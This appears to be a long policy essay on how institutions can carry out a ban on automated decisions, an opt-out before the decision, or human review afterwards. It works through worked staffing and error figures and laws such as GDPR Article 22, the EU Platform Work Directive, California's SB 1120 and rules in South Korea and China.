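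For comparison, the table also includes the system alone and an office that offers both an opt-out and a review of automated refusals. In the last two columns, the error figures are swapped, so the system wrongly refuses 4,000 people and caseworkers would wrongly refuse 3,000.

| Arrangement | Hours | Wrongful refusals left | Hours, errors swapped | Wrongful refusals left, errors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
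| System alone | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Prohibition | 100,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Opt-out | 5,000 | 3,050 | 5,000 | 3,950 |
| Human review | 1,650 | 2,790 | 1,750 | 3,720 |
| Opt-out and review | about 6,570 | about 2,850 | about 6,660 | about 3,680 |

The prohibition results in the most wrongful refusals before the swap and the fewest after it. The opt-out hardly changes the total, adding 50 wrongful refusals in one case and preventing 50 in the other. Review reduces the total in both cases and takes fewer hours than any other arrangement that involves a human.

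Each human decision takes an hour, so the number of hours is also the number of people who got one. If it matters that someone answers for a decision, the hours also measure a benefit, which they would not if only accuracy mattered. With the original figures, a prohibition gives all 100,000 claimants a human decision but leads to 1,000 more wrongful refusals than the system alone.

People who opt out may well have unusual cases, which the opt-out figures don't account for. Someone with an unusual work history, for example, has a good reason to avoid a system designed around typical ones. If the system would wrongly refuse 10% of the 5,000 who opted out, and caseworkers would still wrongly refuse 4%, the opt-out would prevent 300 wrongful refusals instead of adding 50. That would leave 2,700 wrongful refusals, fewer than under review. The office could check this by running the system on opted-out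 claims without using the results.

The office need not prohibit automated decisions just because the system makes more errors than caseworkers would, since review may correct enough of them. Let m be the share of all claimants whom the system wrongly refuses and h the share whom caseworkers would. If a share a of wrongly refused people seek review, and reviewers correct a share c of their refusals, then m(1 − ac) of all claimants remain wrongly refused. This is lower than h whenever ac is greater than 1 − h/m. With the swapped figures, ac has to exceed 25% but is only 7%. If reviewers still corrected 70%, however, review would do better than a prohibition once more than about 36% of wrongly refused people sought it. That would take roughly 2,800 hours of review, so the office could devote many hours to helping people challenge refusals and still save most of the 100,000 hours.

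The institution could also let the system grant claims but require a caseworker to decide every refusal, without waiting for claimants to ask. This would limit the prohibition on automated decisions to refusals. With the original figures, caseworkers would spend 30,000 hours reviewing the system's proposed refusals and, if they again corrected 70% of the wrongful ones, leave 900 people wrongly refused. With the swapped figures, they would spend 31,000 hours and leave 1,200 people wrongly refused. Both results are far better than those of a full prohibition and take less than a third of the caseworker hours. There would be more wrongful payments, up to 2,700 if caseworkers mistakenly overturned a tenth of the rightful refusals. Caseworkers may also correct fewer than 70% of the wrongful refusals if they review 30,000 files knowing that the system is right about nine in ten of them.

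## Carrying out a prohibition on automated decisions

A prohibition on automated decisions can cover every decision or only some. For example, a rule may let software grant benefit claims but require a caseworker to make every refusal. Anyone drafting a prohibition has to choose which outcomes it covers and how much a machine may contribute to a decision.

### What a prohibition forbids and what it leaves open

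The strictest prohibition bans any machine input. The official may not see a score, a ranking or a recommendation, so the machine cannot influence the result. Taken literally, this would stop a caseworker from using a search tool that sorts documents by relevance. A workable version must specify which outputs it bans, for instance any evaluation of the person.

A ban on automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, lets an official see a system's output but requires a person to make the decision. It is hard to say when the output has determined the decision. A score is useful only if it changes some decisions, so the ban has to allow scores to affect outcomes. It must require the official to weigh the score with the other facts and have their own reasons for the outcome.

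A legislature can also ban only adverse automated decisions, so that software can still approve requests. This suits cases where an institution can give everyone who qualifies what they ask for. But when two parents both want custody of a child, every outcome is adverse to somebody, so the ban covers every decision. The same happens when places are limited, because software that chooses who gets a company's 100 trainee jobs also rejects all the other applicants.

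The drafter also has to define "adverse". Software that never refuses a request could still approve 10 physiotherapy sessions when the doctor asked for 30, or leave the request unanswered for months.

A prohibition does not guarantee a correct decision, since a caseworker who misreads the file has still complied. It also does not determine how cases reach the official. If software picks which couriers a delivery company investigates for fraud, the official can clear a courier whom the software wrongly flagged, but no one will review couriers who did the same things and were not flagged.

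### Suspending and dismissing platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, including those who are self-employed. Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" a worker's contract or account, and "any other decision of equivalent detriment". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract, so a platform cannot avoid the requirement by having workers agree to automated decisions when they sign up.

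The word "restrict" matters because a company could otherwise call an automatic suspension a temporary hold while a person looks into the case, even though a driver on hold earns nothing from the app.

The phrase "equivalent detriment" is less clear. The directive requires written reasons when a platform refuses to pay for work, but Article 10(5) doesn't mention pay. Whether software may withhold a courier's earnings therefore depends on whether courts think this is as harmful as a suspension. The same question arises when a courier's account stays open but the courier stops receiving orders. National legislatures can answer it, since the directive lets them adopt rules more favourable to workers.

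Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the EU's platform work directive into national law, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of it. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Until Germany puts the directive into law, a courier there generally cannot enforce Article 10(5) against a private platform, because a directive binds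 states and not companies.

She can still rely on the GDPR. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of EU data protection regulators (EDPB), explains that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or customers gave low ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed against the fine.

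The GDPR forbids neither scoring drivers nor deactivating them, as *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) points out. Uber could have kept its ratings and fraud detection and had a person decide what to do about the results. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". A prohibition requires this review before a suspension begins, unlike a right to have someone reconsider it afterwards.

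### Refusing medical care

Several American states have banned automated refusals to cover medical treatment. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, provides that software used by health insurers "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may still approve requests.

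California's law covers "modify" and "delay" as well as "deny" because a ban on denials alone would leave gaps. "Modify" applies when an insurer approves 10 physiotherapy sessions instead of 30, and "delay" applies when nobody answers a request. California also specifies who must decide, whereas the Platform Work Directive requires only that it be a human. A patient whose insurer refuses a cancer drug needs somebody who understands the drug, and a clerk without that knowledge wouldn't be much use to her, even with full authority and plenty of time.

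Texas went further in a law that took effect in September 2025. It forbids those who review treatment requests for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", but allows such systems for administrative support and fraud detection. Read strictly, this nearly bans any machine input into refusals. A reviewer who refuses treatment partly because of a score may break the rule even if she considered the case carefully, though she would have a much better defence in California. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

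### Reserving judgment to judges

Italy's AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), has been in force since October 2025. Under Article 15, when courts use AI, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and issuing rulings is always reserved to the magistrate ("sempre riservata al magistrato"), a term that in Italy includes prosecutors as well as judges. The same article lets the Ministry of Justice regulate the use of AI for organising the courts, simplifying judicial work and handling ancillary administration.

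Administration and judgment are not always easy to separate. According to Il Post's *La Cassazione sta provando l’AI per smaltire i ricorsi più in fretta* (2026), Italy's highest court of appeal, the Court of Cassation, is testing AI to get through appeals faster. The test covers the preliminary check that an appeal meets the formal requirements, not the judgment, and seems to have gone well. But an appeal that fails a formal check might go no further. If the law reserves every application of the law to magistrates, software may report that a document is missing, but a judge must decide whether that makes the appeal inadmissible.

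The prohibition is harder to apply to drafting. Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi* describes a 2026 interlocutory order in which the Court of Cassation took up the use of generative AI in writing rulings. The order raises the possibility that the court's United Sections, its most authoritative panel, will have to intervene. Article 15 reserves the interpretation of the law and the evaluation of evidence to the judge, and a judge does both in the reasoning of a ruling. A language model that supplies the argument is therefore plainly doing reserved work, even if the judge chose the outcome and so arguably decided the case. A model that only corrects the grammar is not.

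In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin trial judge had violated due process by citing his high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing him to prison. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. He objected to the score partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

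The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in decisions about supervision in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn the judge about its limits, including that it draws on data about groups and that some studies had questioned whether it overstates the risk for minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

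The permitted uses are hard to reconcile with the forbidden ones. A judge may use a low score to divert someone from prison, but a person who isn't diverted goes to prison. The requirement of independent support is more useful because it gives an official a definite task, which is to set the score aside and ask whether the remaining facts would justify the outcome. But an official can easily claim to have met this requirement. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, a claim nobody could check.

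| Law | Outcomes it covers | May the official use a machine's evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Adverse ones: restriction, suspension, termination or equivalent harm | Yes |
| California's SB 1120 | Adverse ones: denying, delaying or modifying care | Yes, within limits |
| Texas's 2025 law | Adverse ones | Not to make any part of the determination |
| Italy's AI law | All judicial decisions | The law reserves the decision but doesn't ban support |
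| *State v. Loomis* | Sentences | Yes, if other factors support the sentence |

Officials are often allowed to do something harmful but not required to do it, and Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, use that fact to argue for human control of weapons. They assume that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. Those laws permit soldiers to kill legitimate targets but never require it, so a soldier can always hold fire. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, didn't shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he saw a "fellow-creature". A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would remove that possibility and could lead armies to use all the force the law permits. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh their argument, and that a weapon that imitated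 human restraint would weaken it. The argument also applies, with less force, to a platform manager who may dismiss a driver but doesn't have to. It applies poorly to a benefits office, where a caseworker usually has no discretion to pay someone who doesn't qualify.

### What the institution has to do

A hypothetical delivery platform has 20,000 couriers. Each week its software flags 600 of them for suspected fraud and suspends their accounts. A new law forbids these automated suspensions, and the company wants to comply without giving up fraud detection.

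A delivery platform should start by giving each flagged account to one person who has the authority to leave it open, and should record who that is before acting on the account. If couriers might threaten staff, the company can give couriers a reference number instead of the person's name and keep the name on file. Formal authority isn't enough, because an employee has a reason to agree with the software if her bonus depends on how fast she clears cases or her manager asks her to explain why she disagreed with it. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give the staff who oversee automated systems the competence, training and authority to override them, and protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. The person who decides on suspensions needs the same protection.

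Next, the company has to define what the software may contribute. A good test is whether the official can check the output against the file. She can check "This account reported two deliveries nine kilometres apart within four minutes" against the delivery records and ask the courier about it, but she can only accept or reject "Fraud probability: 93%". The GDPR doesn't forbid such scores, but an official who relies on one will find it hard to give a reason of her own. The software should be allowed to retrieve records, put events in order, point out missing documents and do arithmetic. It should not be allowed to recommend an outcome, leave documents out of the file or fill in "suspend" as the default answer. Nor should it be allowed to take any interim measure, because freezing an account "pending review" suspends it.

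The order in which the official sees the evidence and the score matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Someone who reads "93%" and then opens the delivery records is likely to look for fraud in them. The company can have her read the records and the courier's explanation first, write down a provisional view, and only then see the score. If she changes her mind, the file will show it, and she should say why. This takes longer, and she may become attached to her first view and ignore a correct warning. She will also still know that the software flagged the courier, but the case sheet can state the suspicion and the evidence for it without indicating how strong the suspicion is.

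The number of cases also determines how many staff the company needs. If each case takes 40 minutes, 600 cases a week take 400 hours. An employee who spends 30 hours a week on casework can handle 45 cases, so the company needs 14 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. If a software update doubles the number of flags, the company will need 27 people but have only 14.

A company whose software flags couriers for suspension should decide in advance what happens to those still awaiting human review. Under a prohibition, their accounts must stay open. If the accounts are closed before review, the suspension is an automated decision, and a larger backlog makes it longer. Leaving accounts open makes the company bear the consequences of understaffing, which it can fix by hiring people or by raising the threshold so that the software flags only as many couriers as its staff can properly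 consider. An institution that instead fixes the number of flags and divides the available staff time among them will end up with officials who sign whatever the software proposes.

Article 10(5) makes no exception for emergencies, so companies need a separate arrangement for them. If a customer reports at two in the morning that a courier has attacked her, someone on call can suspend the courier's account within minutes based on the report. A human has then made the decision, but on little evidence, so the company should have an official make a fuller one once the facts are known.

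Finally, the official has to record her own reasons. The Platform Work Directive requires a written statement of reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect, so the company can't suspend a courier first and work out why afterwards. A useful record can be four plain sentences covering which facts she relied on, which rule the courier broke, why his explanation didn't persuade her, and what part the software's output played. If she writes only "suspend" and a language model expands it into a page, the courier gets reasons that nobody had. The company can use software to translate or tidy what she wrote, provided that she wrote the substance and checks the result.

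### People who would rather have the machine

Lobel thinks the law has this backwards and proposes "automation rights", meaning a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. She would have the law forbid humans to intervene in some circumstances. She complains that lawmakers list the failures of machines without asking how often people fail at the same task, and she wants them to compare the two on performance, scale, opacity, how easily failures come to light, prospects for improvement, and liability. Aviation already has a duty of this kind, since international rules require aircraft to use the autopilot where they fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation. She also cites experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decide, and suspects that laws requiring a human encourage such choices.

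The demand for a fair comparison is reasonable, and many defenders of human decisions don't meet it. But a carefully drawn prohibition wouldn't cover several of her examples. An autopilot doesn't make decisions about anyone's rights. She cites Amit Haim's finding that algorithmic tools helped caseworkers investigate child abuse, but those tools supported a human decision. She also endorses the legal scholar Colleen Chien's proposal for states to clear eligible people's criminal records automatically, so that they don't have to apply. Clearing a record benefits the person, so a ban on adverse decisions wouldn't cover it.

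A ban limited to adverse decisions also answers much of the worry about accuracy. If the benefits office sends caseworkers only the claims that the system would refuse, they cannot wrongly refuse anyone the system would have paid, however bad their decisions are. Any errors they add will be wrongful payments, which cost the public money but don't leave an eligible claimant without an income.

Losing speed matters less than it seems when the fast decision would have been a refusal. Simet and Bacciarelli report a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. This suggests that many workers had nothing to gain from a quick answer. The survey can't establish that people would do better, because workers described their own cases and it doesn't show how often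 human managers get suspensions wrong. A slow refusal can still hurt. For example, a patient who doesn't know whether her insurer will pay can't decide whether to borrow the money or appeal. California's insurers therefore have to use a physician and also meet a deadline, normally five business days, or 72 hours for urgent requests.

Courts are the difficult case because a judgment for one party is a judgment against the other. Limiting the ban to adverse decisions would therefore not reduce the number of cases that human judges must decide, and the backlogs that Ober and Tasioulas cite in India and Brazil run to many millions of cases. Defenders of a ban usually reply, rightly, that litigants have an interest in the process as well as the result: somebody should hear them, decide for reasons and answer for the decision. But someone who has waited nine years for a hearing has had none of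 this. A ban on AI judges can fail by its defenders' own standard if it means that fewer people get a judgment while it still matters to them.

The burden a ban on automated decisions places on a court depends on what software may still do to help the judge. Suppose a court receives 10,000 cases a year and its judges can decide 8,000. After five years, 10,000 cases are waiting, and a new case waits 15 months. If software that checks filings and finds precedents cut the time judges spend on each case by a fifth, the same judges could decide 10,000 a year. The backlog would stop growing but not shrink, and a judge would still decide every case. A court that already has millions of cases waiting would also need more judges or fewer cases.

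A state that bans automated decisions but won't pay for enough judges cannot defend the ban by pointing to the value of a hearing. It could keep the ban for criminal trials, where the public also has an interest in who judges, and relax it where only the parties have much at stake. Two traders disputing a small invoice might both prefer an automated decision this month to a judge's decision in three years, and it is hard to see whom the ban would protect by stopping them.

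## Carrying out an opt-out before the decision

An opt-out would let the two traders settle their dispute by machine while still letting anyone who wanted a judge have one. The institution has to tell people in advance that a machine will decide, accept a request for a human without demanding reasons, and provide one within a reasonable time without penalizing the person who asked.

Two American documents describe how to do this. In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a list of principles for automated systems. The Hill reported that its proposals were nonbinding and had no enforcement mechanism, and the government has since abandoned it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) are binding and cover automated decisions about lending, housing, education,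 employment and health care. Businesses must comply with them by 1 January 2027.

### Telling people and taking their requests

California requires a business to give notice by the time it collects the personal data that the system will use. The notice must name the particular decision, because a phrase like "to make a significant decision" is too vague to inform an applicant. It must also explain how the business will decide about people who opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency added the second requirement after members of the public suggested it, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. This explanation is probably the most useful part of the notice, because people need to know the alternative to decide whether to opt out.

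The hypothetical benefits office could write: "A computer will decide your claim, usually within two days. If you prefer, a caseworker will decide it, which currently takes about three weeks. We will not hold your choice against you." The office should also state how often the system and the caseworkers wrongly refuse people, and that these averages may not apply to an unusual case. A notice that didn't offer a caseworker would be much less useful. Shany suggests in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that knowing you are dealing with an AI system may be meaningless if you cannot ask to switch to a human.

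A Californian business must provide at least two ways to opt out. If it deals with people online, one must be a form linked from the notice, and a cookie banner is not enough. The business may not make people create an account or verify their identity, and they can have someone else make the request for them. A web form and an email address would seem to satisfy the rule, but neither helps someone without internet access. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, the part of the Blueprint on opting out, describes an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that made applicants verify their identity with a smartphone and had no human option readily available. As a result, the applicants who most needed help from a person couldn't get far enough to ask for it. A benefits office should therefore also take requests by phone, on paper and at the counter.

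The institution should not ask people why they are opting out. A claimant who has to explain why she wants a caseworker must persuade the office that her reasons are good enough, and those reasons may involve an illness or past discrimination that has nothing to do with her claim. California lets a business reject an opt-out request only if it has a documented, good-faith belief that the request is fraudulent, and the business must explain that belief to the person.

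The Blueprint had a much larger loophole. It offered an opt-out only "where appropriate", which depended on people's reasonable expectations in the context. On that test, the right shrinks as automation spreads, because a bank, for example, no longer has to provide a human once nobody expects one there.

### The default and the time allowed

The office also has to decide what happens to people who say nothing. In the earlier example, requiring people's consent before using the system on their claims took 19 times as many caseworker hours as letting them opt out. The office could instead make every claimant choose, by leaving both boxes unticked and not accepting the form until the claimant ticks one. This would show what people who would otherwise have said nothing want, though some will tick a box at random to get to the next page. It could also be expensive. If 30% chose a caseworker, the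 office would need 30,000 hours a year, or 20 caseworkers working 1,500 hours each.

An office that can't afford to ask every claimant directly could ask 1,000 of them. If 300 chose a caseworker when asked, but only 50 in 1,000 did so when they had to find the link, the low take-up would be due more to the form than to what people want.

California lets people opt out of the sale of their personal data by setting their browser to send a signal to every business they deal with online (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Proposed Text of Regulations*, 2026). A similar signal for human decisions would help people who never read notices. But the same person may want a machine to approve a phone contract in seconds and a human to consider her mortgage, and a general signal would make her wait for a human in both cases. The signal would work better if it required institutions to show her the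 choice prominently each time.

People also need enough time to opt out. If someone opts out before a Californian business has started processing her data with the system, the business must not start. If she opts out later, it must stop within 15 business days. This deadline works for a lender that reassesses its customers every month, but not for a decision that a machine makes once, in seconds. By the time she finds the opt-out link, she may already have been refused, and the opt-out rule does not require the business to reverse the refusal.

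The benefits office should therefore wait, say, ten days before running the system on a claim, unless the claimant asks for an automated decision sooner. A claimant who opts out should be able to change her mind until a caseworker opens her file, since she may prefer the two-day automated decision if her savings run out while she waits. But the office should not press her to switch. California makes businesses wait at least 12 months before asking someone who opted out to accept the system again.

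### What the person gets instead

If a claimant opts out but the caseworker still sees that the system would refuse the claim, the caseworker is using the system as decision support, and the claimant asked for a decision made without it. California's rules should prevent this, because they bar a business from using the system to process the data of anyone who has opted out. But the rules define the technology by whether it is used to replace human decision-making, so a business might argue that the same software falls outside the definition once an employee reviews its scores. An institution that wants to offer a real alternative should keep the system's evaluations out of opted-out cases altogether, though staff may still use software for clerical work.

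This makes it harder to compare caseworkers with the system. Running the system on opted-out claims in the background would show where the two differ, but it would do what the claimants had refused. The office should ask their permission, or have caseworkers decide a random sample of the other claims.

The human decision should be as good as the institution can reasonably make it. If the benefits office gives opted-out claims to its newest trainees, or doesn't let caseworkers see the documents the system would have used, it is penalising people for opting out. The claimant should also be able to have a second official reconsider a caseworker's refusal, because people make mistakes too.

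Emergencies need their own arrangements. The White House text called for immediate human help in time-critical systems, such as a building manager who can open the door when the card reader fails. If nobody can act in time, a machine may take the smallest temporary step that prevents the harm, and the person who opted out should get her human decision as soon as someone is available. California's agency dropped a proposed exception for security, fraud prevention and safety from its rules, reasoning that businesses could protect themselves by rejecting fraudulent requests or offering a human appeal instead of an opt-out.

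If the claimant has no money for food, the office should move her claim to the front of the queue or make a provisional payment. Otherwise she may have to accept an automated decision because she can't wait for a caseworker.

### Rights to refuse in South Korea and China

South Korea's rules on automated decisions took effect on 15 March 2024, according to Ius Laboris' *New data protection rules in South Korea* (2024). Under the rules, as given in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, a person can object to a fully automated decision that significantly affects her rights or duties. The organisation must then drop the decision or take measures such as reprocessing the case with human involvement, unless it has a compelling reason not to.

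This right applies to a decision that already exists, so it resembles human review more than an opt-out. It is stronger than ordinary review in one way, because the person may be able to stop the decision from applying to her. That helps if a company's software has closed her account. If the software has rejected her job application, refusing the rejection doesn't get her the job, so she needs the second part of the rule, under which someone reconsiders her. She has no right to refuse decisions that rest on the law's provisions for consent, legal authority or a contract. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* explains that a separate law with similar provisions takes precedence for credit evaluation.

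China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse to let an organisation make a decision about them solely by automated means if it would significantly affect their interests. They can also demand an explanation. The article granting these rights doesn't specify when people must object, who must decide instead or how quickly.

| | When the person can choose | What the institution must then do | Status in December 2026 |
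|---|---|---|---|
| White House Blueprint | Before the decision, "where appropriate" | Provide a timely human alternative | Never binding, since abandoned |
| California | Before processing starts; later requests stop further processing | Use the alternative process described in its notice | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | After the decision | Drop the decision or take measures such as redoing it with a human, unless it has a compelling reason not to | In force |
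| China | Not specified | Not decide solely by automated means | In force |

Neither California's rules nor South Korea's would give the benefits office's claimants an opt-out. California's rules apply to businesses, not government bodies, and South Korea's exclude automatic decisions by administrative authorities. Colorado's new law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers decisions about public benefits. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California goes further than Colorado by requiring either an opt-out or a human appeal.

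### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

A Californian business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The business therefore chooses whether a person gets an opt-out or an appeal. The agency says it wants to give businesses "flexibility" in how they address people's concerns.

Most businesses will probably choose the appeal because it takes less work. In the earlier comparison for the benefits office, review took about a third as many hours as the opt-out and left fewer wrongful refusals. Ober and Tasioulas would accept an appeal in place of an opt-out wherever AI is allowed to make the decision at all.

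But an appeal is a poor substitute for an opt-out when someone wanted a human to decide in the first place. Suppose a landlord's software rejects her application for a flat. California's exception doesn't require the landlord to hold the flat while she appeals, so it may be gone before anyone reads her appeal. The landlord must also verify her identity before considering the appeal, which is not allowed for an opt-out. And the reviewer has to analyse the software's output, so she can no longer get a decision made without it.

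California's exception makes good sense if the right to a human decision exists to correct errors, but less if people also have an interest in being heard before anyone decides. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* similarly reads the GDPR as offering people either an opt-out or strong safeguards, but these protect different interests. A legislature could keep most of the flexibility by accepting an appeal as a substitute only when the refusal doesn't take effect until the appeal deadline has passed. The landlord would then have to hold the flat for a few days or offer applicants an opt-out, and many landlords would find the opt-out easier.

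### Staffing the benefits office

An institution that offers an opt-out needs enough staff to decide the cases of the people who use it. Suppose a benefits office receives 5,000 opt-outs a year, and each claim takes a caseworker an hour to decide. If the office has three caseworkers, each with 1,500 hours a year for this work, they can decide 4,500 claims a year, and the backlog grows by 500 claims every year.

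After *t* years, 500*t* claims are waiting. The caseworkers decide 4,500 a year, so a new claimant waits 500*t*/4,500 years, or about 5.8 weeks for every year the shortage has lasted.

| End of year | Claims waiting | Wait for someone who opts out now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | About 6 weeks |
| 2 | 1,000 | About 12 weeks |
| 3 | 1,500 | About 17 weeks |
| 5 | 2,500 | About 29 weeks |

The office has enough staff for nine-tenths of its workload, but after five years a claimant waits more than six months. Each person who opts out also adds an hour to the work ahead of everyone who opts out later. If the manager moves staff from appeals to shorten the queue, people contesting refusals wait longer.

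Hiring someone for 500 hours a year would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't reduce it. It would also leave no spare time, so if one full-time caseworker were ill for three months, another 375 claims would join the queue and stay there. A fourth full-time caseworker would bring capacity to 6,000 claims a year, leaving 1,000 hours to work through the backlog. Clearing it would take six months if the office hired her after the first year, but two and a half years if it waited until the end of the fifth. Her 1,500 hours are less than 2% of the 95,000 that the system saves, so the office would find it hard to argue that it can't afford her.

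The queue may also stop growing without any new staff. Some claimants will see that a caseworker's decision takes twelve weeks and accept the automated one. Once 500 people a year do this, opt-outs fall to 4,500 and the office can keep up. The manager could then accurately report that staffing meets demand and that the opt-out rate has fallen from 5% to 4.5%. But the office is meeting demand only because the wait discourages people, probably those without savings first.

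### Signs that an opt-out is failing

If hardly anyone opts out, the office should ask a sample of people who stayed with the system whether they knew they had a choice and whether they were afraid to use it.

Little public data on take-up is available for comparison. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) couldn't find out how many businesses used automated decision-making in the ways its draft rules covered, so it estimated costs by assuming that 25%, 50% or 100% of the businesses under the state's privacy law did. That gave between 13,082 and 52,326 businesses. The final rules are narrower and don't yet apply. The White House text asked institutions to publish figures on who chose the human alternative, along with average and maximum waiting times for human help. Any institution could publish these figures voluntarily. The maximum is worth including because an average of three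 weeks can hide a few people who waited a year.

A human route can also be quick but careless. Coglianese warns in The Regulatory Review that officials may treat people perfunctorily as well as keep them waiting for years. Experienced staff at the benefits office should recheck a sample of opted-out claims. If they find that caseworkers wrongly refused far more than 4 in 100, the caseworkers might be treating these claimants harshly, or the claimants might have harder cases. Someone would have to read the files to tell which.

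Officials are likely to treat people who opt out harshly if they think that only people with something to hide avoid the machine. This suspicion can be self-fulfilling, because once a lender treats opting out as a bad sign, applicants with good records have a reason to stay with the machine, and those who still opt out are riskier on average. A lender whose staff also handle many doubtful applications can mix these with the opt-outs and remove the labels, so that staff can't tell who opted out. This wouldn't work in the benefits office, where nearly every claim that reaches a caseworker is an opt-out. The manager there should tell caseworkers that opting out is not evidence against a claimant, and keep any record of it away from fraud investigators and out of the data used to train later systems.

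People who are good at dealing with offices may also opt out more often than others. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 claimants are well informed and 15% of them opt out, while only 2.5% of the other 80,000 do. That makes 3,000 opt-outs from the well informed and 2,000 from everyone else, so a fifth of the claimants get three-fifths of the caseworkers' time. The office should help the others use the same choice. The White House text gives the example of "navigators", who help the public apply for health insurance. The US government funded the training of more than 1,500 of them for 2022.

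Navigators will not reach everyone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* mentions research on systems that pass a case to a human when they have low confidence in their output. If the benefits office did this, some claimants would get a caseworker without asking. It would miss the claims that the system gets wrong with high confidence, so claimants would still need the opt-out.

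### When people compete for places

In a competition for a fixed number of places, one person's choice of decision-maker can affect everyone else. In the earlier hiring example, software assessed 9,000 applicants for a trainee scheme and the manager interviewed 300. Suppose 450 applicants opt out, and the manager marks their applications herself and gives each one 5 marks more than the software would. Some of those 450 will then get interviews ahead of equally good applicants who stayed with the software.

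California largely avoids this problem by letting businesses refuse opt-outs in hiring and admissions. The business must use the system solely to assess how well people can perform, and the system must work for that purpose and not discriminate unlawfully. An earlier draft also required the business to have evaluated the system and adopted policies to ensure this. The final rules dropped those steps, so a business can refuse applicants an opt-out without first testing its software, though it breaks the rules if the software doesn't work. It doesn't have to offer them a human appeal either. Competition between applicants may justify limits on how they opt out, but it doesn't explain why they should get neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

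The company could reserve 15 of the 300 interviews for people who opt out, since they make up 5% of the applicants. But this is fair only if they are about as strong as the other applicants, and people who choose a human reader may well be stronger or weaker than average.

It would be better to put everyone's marks on the same scale. The manager could mark the 450 opted-out applications together with 200 chosen at random from the rest, without knowing which are which or what marks the software gave. If she gives the 200 an average of 5 marks more than the software did, the company can subtract 5 from her marks for the 450. At ten minutes each, the 650 applications would take her about 108 hours. The adjustment corrects for her generosity but not for using different criteria to judge trainees, so she and the software need the same written criteria. If the company announces the adjustment in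 advance, applicants also gain less by guessing whether she or the software gives higher marks.

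## Carrying out human review of a contested decision

Most people don't opt out of an automated decision, so they may not think about who decided until a refusal arrives. Suppose a cleaner who earns £950 a month claims a benefit that the hypothetical office pays to people earning less than £1,200. Her employer's payroll firm reported her wages twice, so the office's system counts £1,900 and refuses her. The office now has to have a person decide her claim. It should also find everyone else whose wages the firm reported twice.

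### Three entitlements that are easy to confuse

Article 22 of the GDPR entitles a person, at a minimum, to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. An institution can provide any one of these without the others.

If a caseworker reopens the cleaner's file, sees the £1,900 figure and confirms the refusal, the cleaner has had human intervention but no chance to state her view. If the office offers a comment box that nobody reads, she can state her view but has not contested the decision. If a second program accepts her payslips and reverses the refusal, she has contested the decision successfully without human involvement.

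People may want only part of what a human review can offer. A man who accepts that he doesn't qualify for a loan may still want the bank to record that a former partner ran up his debts. Another applicant may have no argument to make and simply want a person to look at the application. But someone who thinks the decision is wrong usually needs a person who considers what she says and can change the result.

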